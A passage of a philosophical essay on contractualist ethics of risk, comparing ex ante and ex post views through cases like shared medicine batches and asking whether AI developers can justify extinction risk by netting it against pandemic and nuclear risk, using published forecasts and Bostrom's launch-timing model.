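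Guns and Gas pose a problem for the ex post view. In Guns, an ex post contractualist can discount the death by the 37% chance that nobody dies. She would also like to treat cases with the same expected number of deaths alike, since a death is no less bad for the person who dies if others die too. But in Gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. To put the Californians first, she would have to add up forty million trivial complaints, which contractualists refuse to do for the World Cup viewers. Steuwer concludes that the ex post contractualist, too, will sometimes save an identified person over a statistical one.

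Steuwer's distinction also applies to a choice that looks like netting, in a story Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. At an Allied air base in the Second World War, only one pilot in four was surviving. If half the planes had carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half of the pilots could have stayed safe, and the death rate would have dropped from 75% to 50%. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer imagines a version in which all the pilots take off without knowing which planes are carrying the bombs. Each pilot's odds, as far as he knows, are better than before, but Steuwer still objects to the plan because half of them are already doomed. The pilots might not agree, since a pilot who wants to live has good reason to prefer a 50% risk of death to a 75% risk. But if Steuwer is right, lowering everyone's risk, as calculated from what we know, isn't enough to justify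 a policy.

### Whose prospect?

Dust raises a problem for any view that relies on prospects. The Californian who will die has a 1 in 40 million risk of death if we pick her out by her name, whatever it is, and a 100% risk if we pick her out by her genes. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that improving everyone's prospects is therefore ill defined until we say how to describe people. Steuwer reports that Caspar Hare inspired a similar example of Mahtani's.

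Her later paper, *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives a simple case. A doctor is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, but has only one dose of medicine. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4 and no dose gives 0. One patient has arrived, and the doctor doesn't know which. If she gives the full dose to the first to arrive, Alice and Belinda can each expect 5, instead of the 4 they would get from splitting it. But on the same evidence about the same two women, "the second to arrive" can expect 0 instead of 4.

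The problem is widespread. If the doctor has dropped a coin under the sofa and doesn't know how it landed, she can describe someone as "Alice if it's heads, Belinda if it's tails". Mahtani doesn't want to favor one set of descriptions, because choosing one would already be a moral decision. She would say that a policy improves everyone's prospects only if it does so under *every* set of descriptions that the decision-maker knows to cover each person exactly once.

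That test is very demanding. It seems to allow the description "the child who will do worst under Vaccine 2", which picks out a child who is practically certain to die and would have lived under Vaccine 1. We could then no longer say that Vaccine 2 is better for everyone, and Frick's argument for it would fail. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) also objects to Mahtani's solution. In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Johan Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk propose another solution, modelled on one from the logic of knowledge, and argue that the damage would be limited even without it.

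For a contractualist, the best reply is probably Steuwer's, that we should count a description if it picks out a definite person before we act and tells us something morally relevant about her situation. "Whoever the roulette ball hits" doesn't meet this condition, but "the person in the ordinary glass box" does, so we should save her whether or not we can see her face. Mahtani would rightly point out that deciding what is relevant is a moral choice. But contractualists already make such choices when they apply Scanlon's test, which considers what someone in a certain *position* has reason to object to.

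One drawback of this reply is that a vaccine that kills through random mutations may be permissible when one that kills the same number through a hidden gene isn't. Steuwer accepts this, because the hidden gene dooms particular people, while random mutations leave everyone a real chance of surviving. One might also worry that if the laws of physics settle everything in advance, every victim is already doomed. Steuwer replies that an outcome counts as settled only if it is settled at the level at which people make choices. Someone can choose to toss a coin, but not the exact force that makes it land heads. By that standard, road accidents are still a matter of chance.

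### Fifty cents for Jeb

Another objection concerns what happens after the harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, returns to Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path, but in this version Jeb survives and loses an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from aviation, and each has a one in a million chance of an injury like his. Compensating someone for the injury would take $500,000. We could pay that amount to everyone who gets hurt, or pay all ten million people fifty cents each in advance and nothing afterwards.

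Paying everyone in advance and paying only the injured are each worth fifty cents to each person beforehand, and each would cost about $5 million. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer paying the injured, and if the advance payment rose to a dollar, she would have to prefer the advance payment. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid.

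One could reply that people fear ending up like Jeb, or that they dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would compensate for that fear or dislike and still leave Jeb with almost nothing. A more promising reply is that we have a separate duty to help injured people. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, we are still being callous. If it is generous enough to make up for Jeb's loss, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too and no longer have to ban flying.

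The ex ante contractualist should probably accept the generous duty. Frick's decomposition test already supports this, because refusing to help Jeb is a separate act that we would have to justify to him after the accident. Accepting the duty would remove some of her advantage over the ex post view, but perhaps not where the risk is fatal, since no payment can make up for someone's death.

After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it. In one way this weakens Endörfer's objection, because no one would be left to refuse help to a victim. But it also rules out later compensation, a safeguard that makes many ordinary risks easier to accept. Anything a developer offers people in return for the risk of extinction has to reach them beforehand. In the argument for netting, that benefit is a lower risk of dying in other catastrophes.

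### Losers we can pick out in advance

It is therefore important that everyone actually gets this benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a coming pandemic will kill 10% of the population, and that advanced AI would prevent it but carry a 1% risk of extinction. If nobody knows who would die in the pandemic, each person's risk of death appears to drop from 10% to 1%.

But suppose that survival depends on a gene that people already have. For the nine in ten who are immune, AI raises the risk from 0 to 1%, even if none of them knows it. On Steuwer's view, they have a complaint. The developer may still be justified, since the people without the gene have a much stronger complaint against being left to die in the pandemic. But she would then be endangering some people to save others, whereas if survival were a matter of chance, she could say that she was only exchanging a larger risk for a smaller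 one within each person's life. The same difficulty arises more obviously with anyone who foreseeably loses from early AI.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that philosophers are wrong to use one model of risk for every case, and that the ex ante model suits cases where people's claims don't conflict when we have to act. Netting is safest under the same condition, when nobody can be identified beforehand as the loser, whether by name or by any fact about them already settled. If AI would kill everyone or no one, the added danger singles out nobody, so a developer should look for the losers among people who had little to fear from pandemics or nuclear war.

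## A catastrophe that kills everyone or no one

In all of Frick's vaccine cases, some children live and others die. Extinction is a common-fate risk, meaning that either everyone dies or no one does. To see what difference this makes, we can keep each person's risk the same and change only how the deaths depend on one another.

Suppose that ten people have a chronic illness. A medicine will cure each of them unless it kills them, and each has a 10% chance of dying from it. Let a healthy life be worth 100, life with the illness 80, and death 0. The danger could come about in three ways:

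- Lottery: exactly one of the ten doses is lethal, and nobody knows which.
- Independent risks: each dose comes from its own batch, and each batch has a 10% chance of being lethal.
- Common-fate risk: all ten doses come from a single batch, which has a 10% chance of being lethal.

| Form of the risk | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that someone dies | Ex post complaint against giving the medicine | Ex post complaint against withholding it |
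|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 10% | 1 | 100% | 80 | 20 |
| Independent risks | 10% | 1 | 65% | 52 | 20 |
| Common-fate risk | 10% | 1 | 10% | 8 | 18 |

Each person expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 with the medicine and 80 without it. These prospects are the same in all three cases, so an ex ante contractualist will give the medicine in each.

The last two columns use Otsuka's discount, which multiplies a complaint by the chance that *somebody* will have it. A person whom the medicine kills loses 80. In the lottery this complaint counts in full, because one of the ten is certain to die. With separate batches, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so the complaint shrinks to 52. With a shared batch, the chance is 10% and the complaint shrinks to 8. A person left ill misses a gain of 20, which we discount by the chance that the medicine would have cured anyone. That chance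 is 90% with a shared batch and practically 100% otherwise, so the complaint is 18 with a shared batch and about 20 otherwise. An ex post contractualist who applies this discount therefore gives the medicine only if the batch is shared.

She then agrees with the ex ante contractualist because if any of the ten dies, they all do. The two complaints, 18 and 8, differ by 10, which is what each person expects to gain from the medicine.

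### What sharing a fate settles

With a shared batch, both contractualists would give the medicine if the risk were below 20% and withhold it if the risk were higher, so their agreement doesn't depend on the figure of 10%. This limit stays the same however many people take the medicine. With separate batches, the ex post limit falls from about 2.8% for ten people to about 1 in 3.5 million for a million.

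So sharing a fate removes the dispute between the two views, but it doesn't make a risk acceptable. If the shared batch had a 30% chance of being lethal, it would be a bad bet for each of the ten, and both contractualists would refuse it. The limit also doesn't fall as the group grows, which is troubling. On these values, both would accept a 19% chance of killing eight billion people to cure them of this illness. As with the paralysed leg, four-fifths of a healthy life is probably too low a value for life with the illness, but a higher value would lower the limit without making it depend on how many people could die.

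The agreement has two conditions. First, the ex post contractualist must discount possible deaths, because if she counted each one in full, she would refuse the medicine in all three cases. Second, people must have equal stakes. If some have much more to lose by dying or to gain from a cure, the strongest complaint may belong to different people in different outcomes.

When both conditions hold, the argument from certain loss no longer applies, because there will probably be no victim. It also no longer matters how we describe people. With a shared batch, any description that is sure to pick out exactly one of the ten gives a risk of 10%. This is true even if the batch is already lethal or harmless and we don't know which, because it would still kill all ten or none. Much of the uncertainty about advanced AI is presumably of this kind.

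In one respect, the ex post contractualist is less cautious than the ex ante contractualist. Suppose ten people face either a 10% chance that they all die or a 10% chance that one of them, picked at random, dies. For the ex post contractualist, the strongest discounted complaint is the same in both cases, because the probability that someone dies is the same. The ex ante contractualist sees a large difference, because each person's risk of death is 10% in the first case and 1% in the second.

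### Risks that create no inequality

Welfare economists have reached a similar result without relying on contractualism. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, looks for a way to rank risky policies that considers both inequality and people's prospects. One of his axioms covers policies under which everyone fares equally well in every outcome. He thinks we should prefer whichever of these policies gives everyone the highest expected well-being, because the whole population is then like one person taking a risk.

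He proposes converting each possible outcome into the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of that level. For example, we could average the square roots of people's well-being and square the result. If one of the ten dies and the other nine are healthy, this gives (9 × 10 / 10)² = 81, although their average well-being is 90. The expected level is then 81 in the lottery, 81.9 with separate batches and 90 with a shared batch. The value for the shared batch is the full 90 because a shared batch creates no inequality.

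Fleurbaey prefers this to the more common egalitarian method of adding up the square roots and taking the expected total. That method can override people's prospects even when everyone gets the same outcome. If the illness left everyone at 85 instead of 80, the method would favor withholding the shared batch (√85 ≈ 9.2, against 0.9 × 10 = 9), although the medicine gives each of the ten people an expected 90.

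One argument against ex ante reasoning also does not apply to shared fates. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine leaves both with impaired vision, worth 0.8. The other gives one boy perfect vision, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with even odds for each boy. This gamble has an expected value of 0.825 for each of them. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, so she would reject the gamble if she knew which boy would lose, whichever boy it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should therefore reject it now.

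This reasoning fails if a single coin toss instead gives both boys perfect vision or leaves both severely impaired. Teresa would want the gamble if she knew the toss would give them perfect vision and the safe medicine if she knew it wouldn't, so she can't work out in advance what she would choose with full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. But they also set aside cases in which someone inflicts harm, so this concession doesn't permit imposing a shared danger.

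If AI and the catastrophes it would help prevent would each kill everyone or no one, and people have equal stakes, both kinds of contractualist can compare the total chance of extinction with and without AI to judge whether the risk it removes offsets the risk it adds. They may disagree again if the other catastrophes would leave survivors.

### Ten patients against 100 million people

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) asks how strong a claim people have to protection from a common-fate risk. A philanthropist can either pay to treat ten patients, who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or fund research on AI security. In a country of 100 million people, everyone faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime, and his donation to the research would halve this risk. Expected deaths would fall from 100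 to 50, so the research would save 40 more lives on average than the treatment.

Ex ante, the treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by almost 100 percentage points, while the research raises each citizen's by one in two million. If we compare complaints in pairs, each patient's complaint is clearly stronger than any citizen's.

According to Curran, an ex post contractualist could choose the research if the citizens' risks were independent. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it, so the research would prevent about 50 deaths. But when the risk is shared, either all 100 million die or none do, and the research lowers the probability that everyone dies by only 0.00005 percentage points. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint by 99.99995%, which leaves it as weak as it was ex ante.

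*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives a smaller example. We have five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people need one dose each as a vaccine, and without the vaccine exactly one of them will get the disease. Ex ante, Bernard's complaint is about five times as strong as anyone else's, but ex post each side has a complaint about death. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that all five get the disease and an 80% chance that none do. Their individual risks are the same as before, but the ex post complaint on their side is only a fifth as strong, and both views favor Bernard.

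One could object that harms that never happen don't ground complaints. Either 100 million people die or nobody does, and if nobody dies, it is hard to see what anyone could complain about *ex post*. But we have to decide before we know the outcome, so a theory that depended on knowing it couldn't guide us. We can only ask how we would justify ourselves in each possible outcome, and give less weight to the unlikely ones. Curran adds that without this discount, we could never allow a flight path over an inhabited island, which is the problem of moral gridlock again. This seems a good answer, although it brings the ex post view much closer to the ex ante one. Because extinction would leave nobody to complain, contractualists who want to take it seriously have little choice but to count complaints in advance.

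### The sacrifice test

Partial aggregation might still favor the research, since 100 million complaints, each worth one two-millionth of a death, add up to 50 deaths. But partial aggregation only allows adding up complaints that are *relevant* to the patients' complaints, and Curran argues that these 100 million aren't.

She builds on Alex Voorhoeve's idea that people may give their own lives extra weight, but only up to a point. Under her resulting "sacrifice test", a lesser harm is relevant to a greater one only if you may let someone else suffer the greater harm to avoid the lesser one yourself. You may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches aren't relevant to deaths.

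To apply the test to risks, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across the road. Nobody else can help, visibility is poor, and there is a tiny chance that a car will kill Harry if he crosses. Most people would say he has to cross. A tiny risk of death therefore isn't relevant to a near-certain death, and we can't add up 100 million such risks to outweigh the ten patients. Curran also asks what the philanthropist could say to the patients if he funded the research. If the risks are independent, he could tell them that about fifty other people would otherwise have died, but if the risk is shared, he is almost certain that treating them would not have led to anyone's death.

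Kacper Kowalczyk pointed out to Curran that we could check for relevance *before* discounting. Death is relevant to death, so all 100 million complaints would be relevant and could outweigh the patients' complaints even after the discount. Curran replies that the same procedure would forbid the flight path. Before any discount, the passengers' convenience isn't relevant to the islander's death, so no number of shorter flights could justify even the smallest risk of it.

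Curran stresses that the claims in her case are weak because the research reduces the risk by so little, not because claims to protection from extinction are always weak. If a project could cut everyone's risk by a full percentage point, each person's claim would be 20,000 times as strong. She also allows that her argument may count against restrictions on aggregation instead of against the research. She thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, and suspects that no theory can consistently do this while also forbidding us to let one person die to spare many people some inconvenience.

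### Weak claims and weak complaints

If a tiny reduction in a shared risk gives people only a weak claim, a tiny increase should apparently give them only a weak complaint. Suppose that a developer can cure the ten patients only by running an AI system that has a five-in-ten-million chance of killing all 100 million citizens. On average, running the system would kill 50 people and save ten. But each citizen's complaint is about two million times weaker than each patient's, so both kinds of contractualist seemingly must let the developer run it.

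Curran doesn't draw this conclusion. Her paper is about beneficence, or our reasons to help people, whereas the citizens here are objecting to harm. Still, much of her reasoning applies here. Her definition of a complaint doesn't depend on the source of the danger. And she thinks the passengers' convenience justifies the flight path, even though it puts the islander in danger.

The sacrifice test concerns the risks Harry must take himself, so it doesn't directly settle what risks he may impose on others. But suppose he is driving the child to a hospital, and hurrying a little adds a one-in-two-million chance that he will kill a pedestrian. It seems clear that he may hurry. Even if treating harm as worse than failing to help made the citizens' complaints ten times as strong, they would still be 200,000 times weaker than the patients'.

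So the implication seems to follow for a tiny risk that someone imposes once. But a general principle allowing such risks is harder to defend, because 10,000 systems like this one would together carry a risk of about 0.5%.

It is also unclear whether the implication extends to much larger risks. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of killing all 100 million people. If crossing the road carried a 1% chance of death, Harry might be permitted not to cross, and at 10% he surely would be. If a 1% risk is enough to make the citizens' complaints relevant, a partial aggregationist can add them together, treat the total as equivalent to a million deaths, and forbid the system.

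A contractualist who never aggregates compares complaints only one person at a time. A patient who is certain to die has a complaint 100 times as strong as that of someone facing a 1% risk, so curing one patient could justify a 1% chance of killing everyone in the country, or even the world. That is very hard to believe. If the risks were independent, the ex post contractualist could avoid this conclusion, because about a million citizens would die and each would have a complaint as strong as the patient's. When the risk is shared, she discounts each citizen's complaint to 1% of its strength and reaches the same verdict as the ex ante contractualist. They agree only because neither gives any weight to the number of people who would die.

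Netting avoids this problem because it compares an added risk with a reduction in the *same person's* risk. The complaints on both sides may be weak, but neither is weighed against anyone's near-certain death. The problem returns if a developer defends a shared danger by pointing to particular patients whom AI would cure.

### Is it worse if everyone dies together?

Many people think we should be more averse to catastrophes than to other risks with the same expected number of deaths. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, defined this attitude formally and showed that it conflicts with a preference for sharing risks equally.

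The conflict appears with just two people. Suppose we can either give one person a 20% risk of death and the other none, or give each an independent risk of 10%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but sharing the risk creates a 1% chance that both people die. If *u* is the value of an outcome with a given number of deaths, we prefer to share the risk only if *u*(0) + *u*(2) is greater than 2*u*(1). That preference is "risk prone" about the number of deaths. Someone averse to catastrophe would instead put the whole 20% on one person. A contractualist has good reason to resist this, because it doubles that person's risk to avoid an outcome that is no worse for either victim than dying alone.

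Most people may nevertheless be averse to catastrophe. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for everyone. Their results suggest that a majority prefer the single certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse choice here. In the medicine example, this means preferring the lottery to separate batches, whereas an ex post contractualist who discounts would object more to the lottery. The comparison didn't involve a shared fate, and the results don't show whether the majority were right.

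Keeney's result also assumes that risks are independent, but in real catastrophes they are usually correlated. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends the result to correlated risks and derives conditions under which more equality and more correlation together make a situation more catastrophic. In the medicine example, if the badness of an outcome is the square of the number of deaths, the expected badness is 1 in the lottery, 1.9 with separate batches and 10 with a shared batch. Someone who judges outcomes this way would therefore object most to the shared batch, which the ex post contractualist was willing to use.

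But it is unclear who could complain about the extra badness. On the values used so far, a person who dies with nine others loses no more than a person who dies alone. A contractualist would have to either ignore the size of the disaster or appeal to a moral principle outside contractualism, as Frick does when he invokes general well-being.

Alternatively, people may have a personal stake in who dies with them. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, suggest that soldiers might rather patrol a dangerous area together than separately, even at the same risk, because death is easier to face in company. They also describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat only big enough for two. The skipper can draw lots for the places, or let everyone board and accept a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and all four die. Each passenger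 has a 50% risk of death either way. Someone averse to catastrophe would draw lots, someone who values a common fate would let everyone board, and someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths would be indifferent. Gajdos and colleagues don't take a side, and they think societies may differ in their views.

A contractualist can count such preferences when they affect how well a person's own life goes, but they don't all favor the same option. If a mother and her two children are among the ten people who take the medicine, she has a 20% chance of outliving one of her children in the lottery and a 17% chance of outliving at least one with separate batches. With a shared batch the chance is zero, so she might prefer that. But someone who has spent her life on a scientific problem, or on keeping a language alive, may lose more if nobody is left to carry on her work. For her, a 1%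 chance of extinction could be considerably worse than a 1% chance of dying in an accident. Netting would then have to involve more than subtracting probabilities of death, since some ways of dying would be worse for her than others.

Fleurbaey suspects that aversion to catastrophe is attractive only because we worry that a disaster for one generation will endanger the existence of the next. His framework excludes this possibility by assuming a fixed population that already includes any future generations who matter. That may explain why it doesn't seem especially terrible for ten patients to share a lethal batch. But it is less reassuring about extinction, which would prevent any later generations from existing.

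## AI extinction risk against pandemic and nuclear risk

If an extinction would kill everyone together, a contractualist of either kind can simply ask whether premise 5 of the argument for netting is true, that is, whether AI lowers each person's total chance of dying. As before, *a* is the chance that AI kills everyone and *b* the chance that something else does if nobody builds it. Let *r*, earlier written *b′*, be the chance that something else still does if AI succeeds. With AI, a person has to survive both *a* and *r*, so AI improves her odds only if

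(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 1 − *b*

Suppose the background risk of extinction, *b*, is 2%, and a successful AI would cut it to 0.5%. AI then lowers the total risk only if 1 − *a* is greater than 0.98/0.995, which means that *a*, the risk from AI itself, must be below about 1.5%. If AI cut the background risk only to 1%, the limit would be about 1%. Even if AI removed the background risk, the limit would be 2%. So reducing other risks can't justify a 10% chance of extinction from AI unless the chance of extinction from everything else is above 10%.

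The formula ignores when death comes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have an average of forty years left to live. If the background risk falls evenly over those years, someone with forty years left who dies in a pandemic or war will lose twenty years on average, while someone killed by an AI at launch will lose all forty. Measured in expected years of life, the limit on *a* is therefore about 0.75%, half of what it was. Bostrom accepts far higher risks, mainly because he expects superintelligence to cure disease and ageing, a separate benefit from protection against pandemics and war.

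### What the published estimates imply

The research group AI Impacts conducted the newest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey, so the mean rose much less than the median.

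The answers vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in what is apparently the same survey, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. Some prominent people in the field give numbers near the middle of this range but expect the danger soon. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said that an estimate of 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

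None of these numbers is quite *a*. The survey question includes outcomes in which people lose power but stay alive, which makes the answers too high as estimates of *a*. It also covers future AI in general, which makes them too low, because a researcher who expects governments to stop dangerous systems may give a low number even if she thinks building one would be very dangerous. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

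For *b* and *r* we need forecasts of the other dangers, ideally from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest among recent work, but it covers any catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and most of those would be far less severe than extinction. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts about a slow future, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow future and 10% in the rapid one, where the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

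That leaves about 5% for causes other than AI if progress is rapid. For the slow future, the institute reports that the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. This arithmetic is rough, because medians from different questions don't have to be consistent with each other. But it gives no sign that these experts expect rapid AI progress to remove much of the danger from pandemics and war, and it suggests that the total risk is roughly twice as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

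Older forecasts separate extinction by cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, the forecasters tried to persuade one another over several rounds of discussion. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.074% from nuclear war. The experts' estimates for their own fields were 3% for AI, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear war.

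| Forecast | Risk from AI | Background risk | Does netting succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.4% | No |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.08% | No |
| Experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.5% | No |
| AI experts, 2026: over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% with rapid progress | About 5% | No |

The background risk in the first three rows is the risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and in the last row it is the risk from everything except AI. In each row, netting fails even if AI would remove the background risk entirely. On Ord's numbers, netting still fails when other dangers are included. He put the total risk at one in six, which leaves about 7.4% for everything except AI.

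The superforecasters and the experts differed by a factor of eight on the probability that AI causes extinction, and we can't yet tell from their records which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, though such questions are a weak test of judgment about extinction. The disagreement hardly matters for netting, however, because both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war and engineered pathogens combined.

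The 2024 survey has no matching figures for pandemics or war. If we use its median of 10% for AI, netting would need a background risk of extinction above 10%, which is higher than any of the figures above. But netting might succeed for the researchers who said 1% or less. If we combine their 1% with the 1.5% that the experts gave for war and pathogens in 2022, AI would have to remove about two thirds of the background risk. This combination is weak because it takes one number from people who worry little about AI and the other from people who worry about other risks. The superforecasters also gave a low risk for AI, but they gave even lower risks for the other threats.

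### A danger that comes once and a danger that accumulates

One possible reply is that a forecast ending in 2100 leaves out the long-term reduction in risk that could justify the gamble. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks, which people face as long as they remain in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which they face when they try to leave it. A nuclear standoff is a state risk, because each year brings another chance of war. Launching superintelligence looks more like a step risk. If the launch goes well, the danger from it is over, and the new system may also end some state risks.

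State risks accumulate over time. A background risk of 2% over forty years is about 0.05% a year, and at that rate it reaches 10% in about 210 years. Given enough time, a constant background risk adds up to more than any one-off risk short of certain death. Someone who cares about humanity's survival over thousands of years might therefore accept a 10% chance of extinction now to escape the background risk.

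A contractualist can't use this reasoning on behalf of people alive today. The complaint against not building AI belongs to a particular person, who will die long before those 210 years have passed unless AI also extends her life. Nothing that happens after her death affects her risk of dying. Ending a state risk mostly benefits later generations, whose complaints face the non-identity problem.

The danger from AI probably also comes more than once. Assuming the rapid future, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. About half of the century's risk comes after 2050, two decades or more after AI has matched the best humans. People may go on facing new systems, new users and new ways of losing control. If so, *a* has to include all the danger from AI over a person's remaining life, and a developer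 who counts only the danger at launch will underestimate *a*.

### Will the risk stay low?

The reply also assumes that *r* would be small. Much of the writing on existential risk makes a similar assumption, which Thorstad (2023) challenges in *High risk, low reward* and calls the time of perils hypothesis. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if we survive the next few centuries.

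He argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. In his simple starting model, every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of being the last. If that risk is 20%, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then adds a tenth of the value of one century, because survivors still face the same risk in every later century.

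The hypothesis changes this result greatly. If the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about sixteen centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the risk drops to 0.1% but only after twenty centuries, the cut is worth just 0.4 centuries.

Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect such a drop. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the improvements they have in mind look too small. For example, uniting all countries would give decision-makers a reason to consider everyone's safety, not just their own citizens'. But the largest countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's population, so this could make safety at most twenty times as important to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that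 societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks are driven more by technology than by consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a country that learned to push asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

He explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself would end the time of perils, so he hasn't refuted the idea that a successful AI would make *r* small. But he has shown how much that idea needs an argument. People who think that risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and a successful AI would presumably produce many more of them.

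Netting requires less than the hypothesis does, because a person alive now needs only a few decades of low risk, not thousands of centuries. But if AI compressed a hundred years of weapons research into ten, she would live through dangers that would otherwise have arrived after her death, and *r* could be larger than *b*. The inequality would then fail for every value of *a*, including zero.

### Never, later or by other means

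So far, we have compared building AI only with never building it, but we could also build it later. Bostrom rightly points out that we would still face other risks without AI. He treats launching now or never as only the simplest version of the choice, and spends most of his paper on when to launch. He describes a minimal model, due to Binder (2021), that weighs the danger of launching against the background risk that accumulates while we wait. We should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work removes more danger than another year of exposure to background risk adds.

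In the earlier example, *b* is 2% and *r* is 0.5%, so AI would protect a person from about 1.5 percentage points of risk over forty years, or slightly less than 0.04 points a year. Suppose that launching today carries a 1% risk of extinction and that safety work reduces this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 0.1 points of launch risk and gives up less than half that much protection. Waiting is worthwhile for about nine years, until the launch risk *a* is slightly below 0.4%.

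| Choice | Total chance of extinction over forty years |
|---|---|
| Never build AI | 2% |
| Launch now | About 1.5% |
| Launch in nine years | About 1.2% |

Launching AI now passes the netting test compared with never building it, but fails compared with waiting. A person can complain if *any* available alternative would be better for her, so a developer who shows that having AI is better than never having it has ruled out only one alternative.

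In Bostrom's own models, the best delay is usually short, often between a few months and a few years. This is partly because he counts ordinary deaths during the wait, which are far more common than deaths in extinctions. If AI protected people only from pandemics and war, waiting would do much less harm. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore often recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment. He also finds that both very fast and very slow progress on safety favor an earlier launch, because fast progress soon removes the danger and slow progress leaves little to gain by waiting.

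A company might object that waiting isn't one of its options, because a competitor will continue if it stops. This objection has some merit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and would monitor smaller training runs down to a hundredth of that size. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarianism, and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

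But if every company takes its competitors' recklessness as given, each can claim to add almost no danger, because someone else would otherwise build a very similar system. Netting then permits any developer who is slightly more careful than the next one. Scanlon's test avoids this because it applies to principles that everyone would follow. Under a principle that requires developers to wait for adequate safety work, the competitors wait too. A company may still have to decide how to respond when others wrongly break the principle, but that decision can't show that the race itself is justifiable to the people it endangers.

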